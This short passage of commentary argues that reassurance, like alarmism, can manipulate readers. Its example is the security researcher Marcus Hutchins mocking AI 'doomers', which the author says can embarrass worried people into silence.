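Reassurance can manipulate people in the same way. Shapira's *Top Cybersecurity Expert Calls AI Doomers "F\*\*king Stupid"* quotes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who refused to discuss how to stop an "imaginary god machine" and added, "I'm not 12 years old." Hutchins also doubts that superintelligence is physically possible, and people can examine that claim. But the remark about being 12 might embarrass a worried reader into silence whether or not the danger is real.
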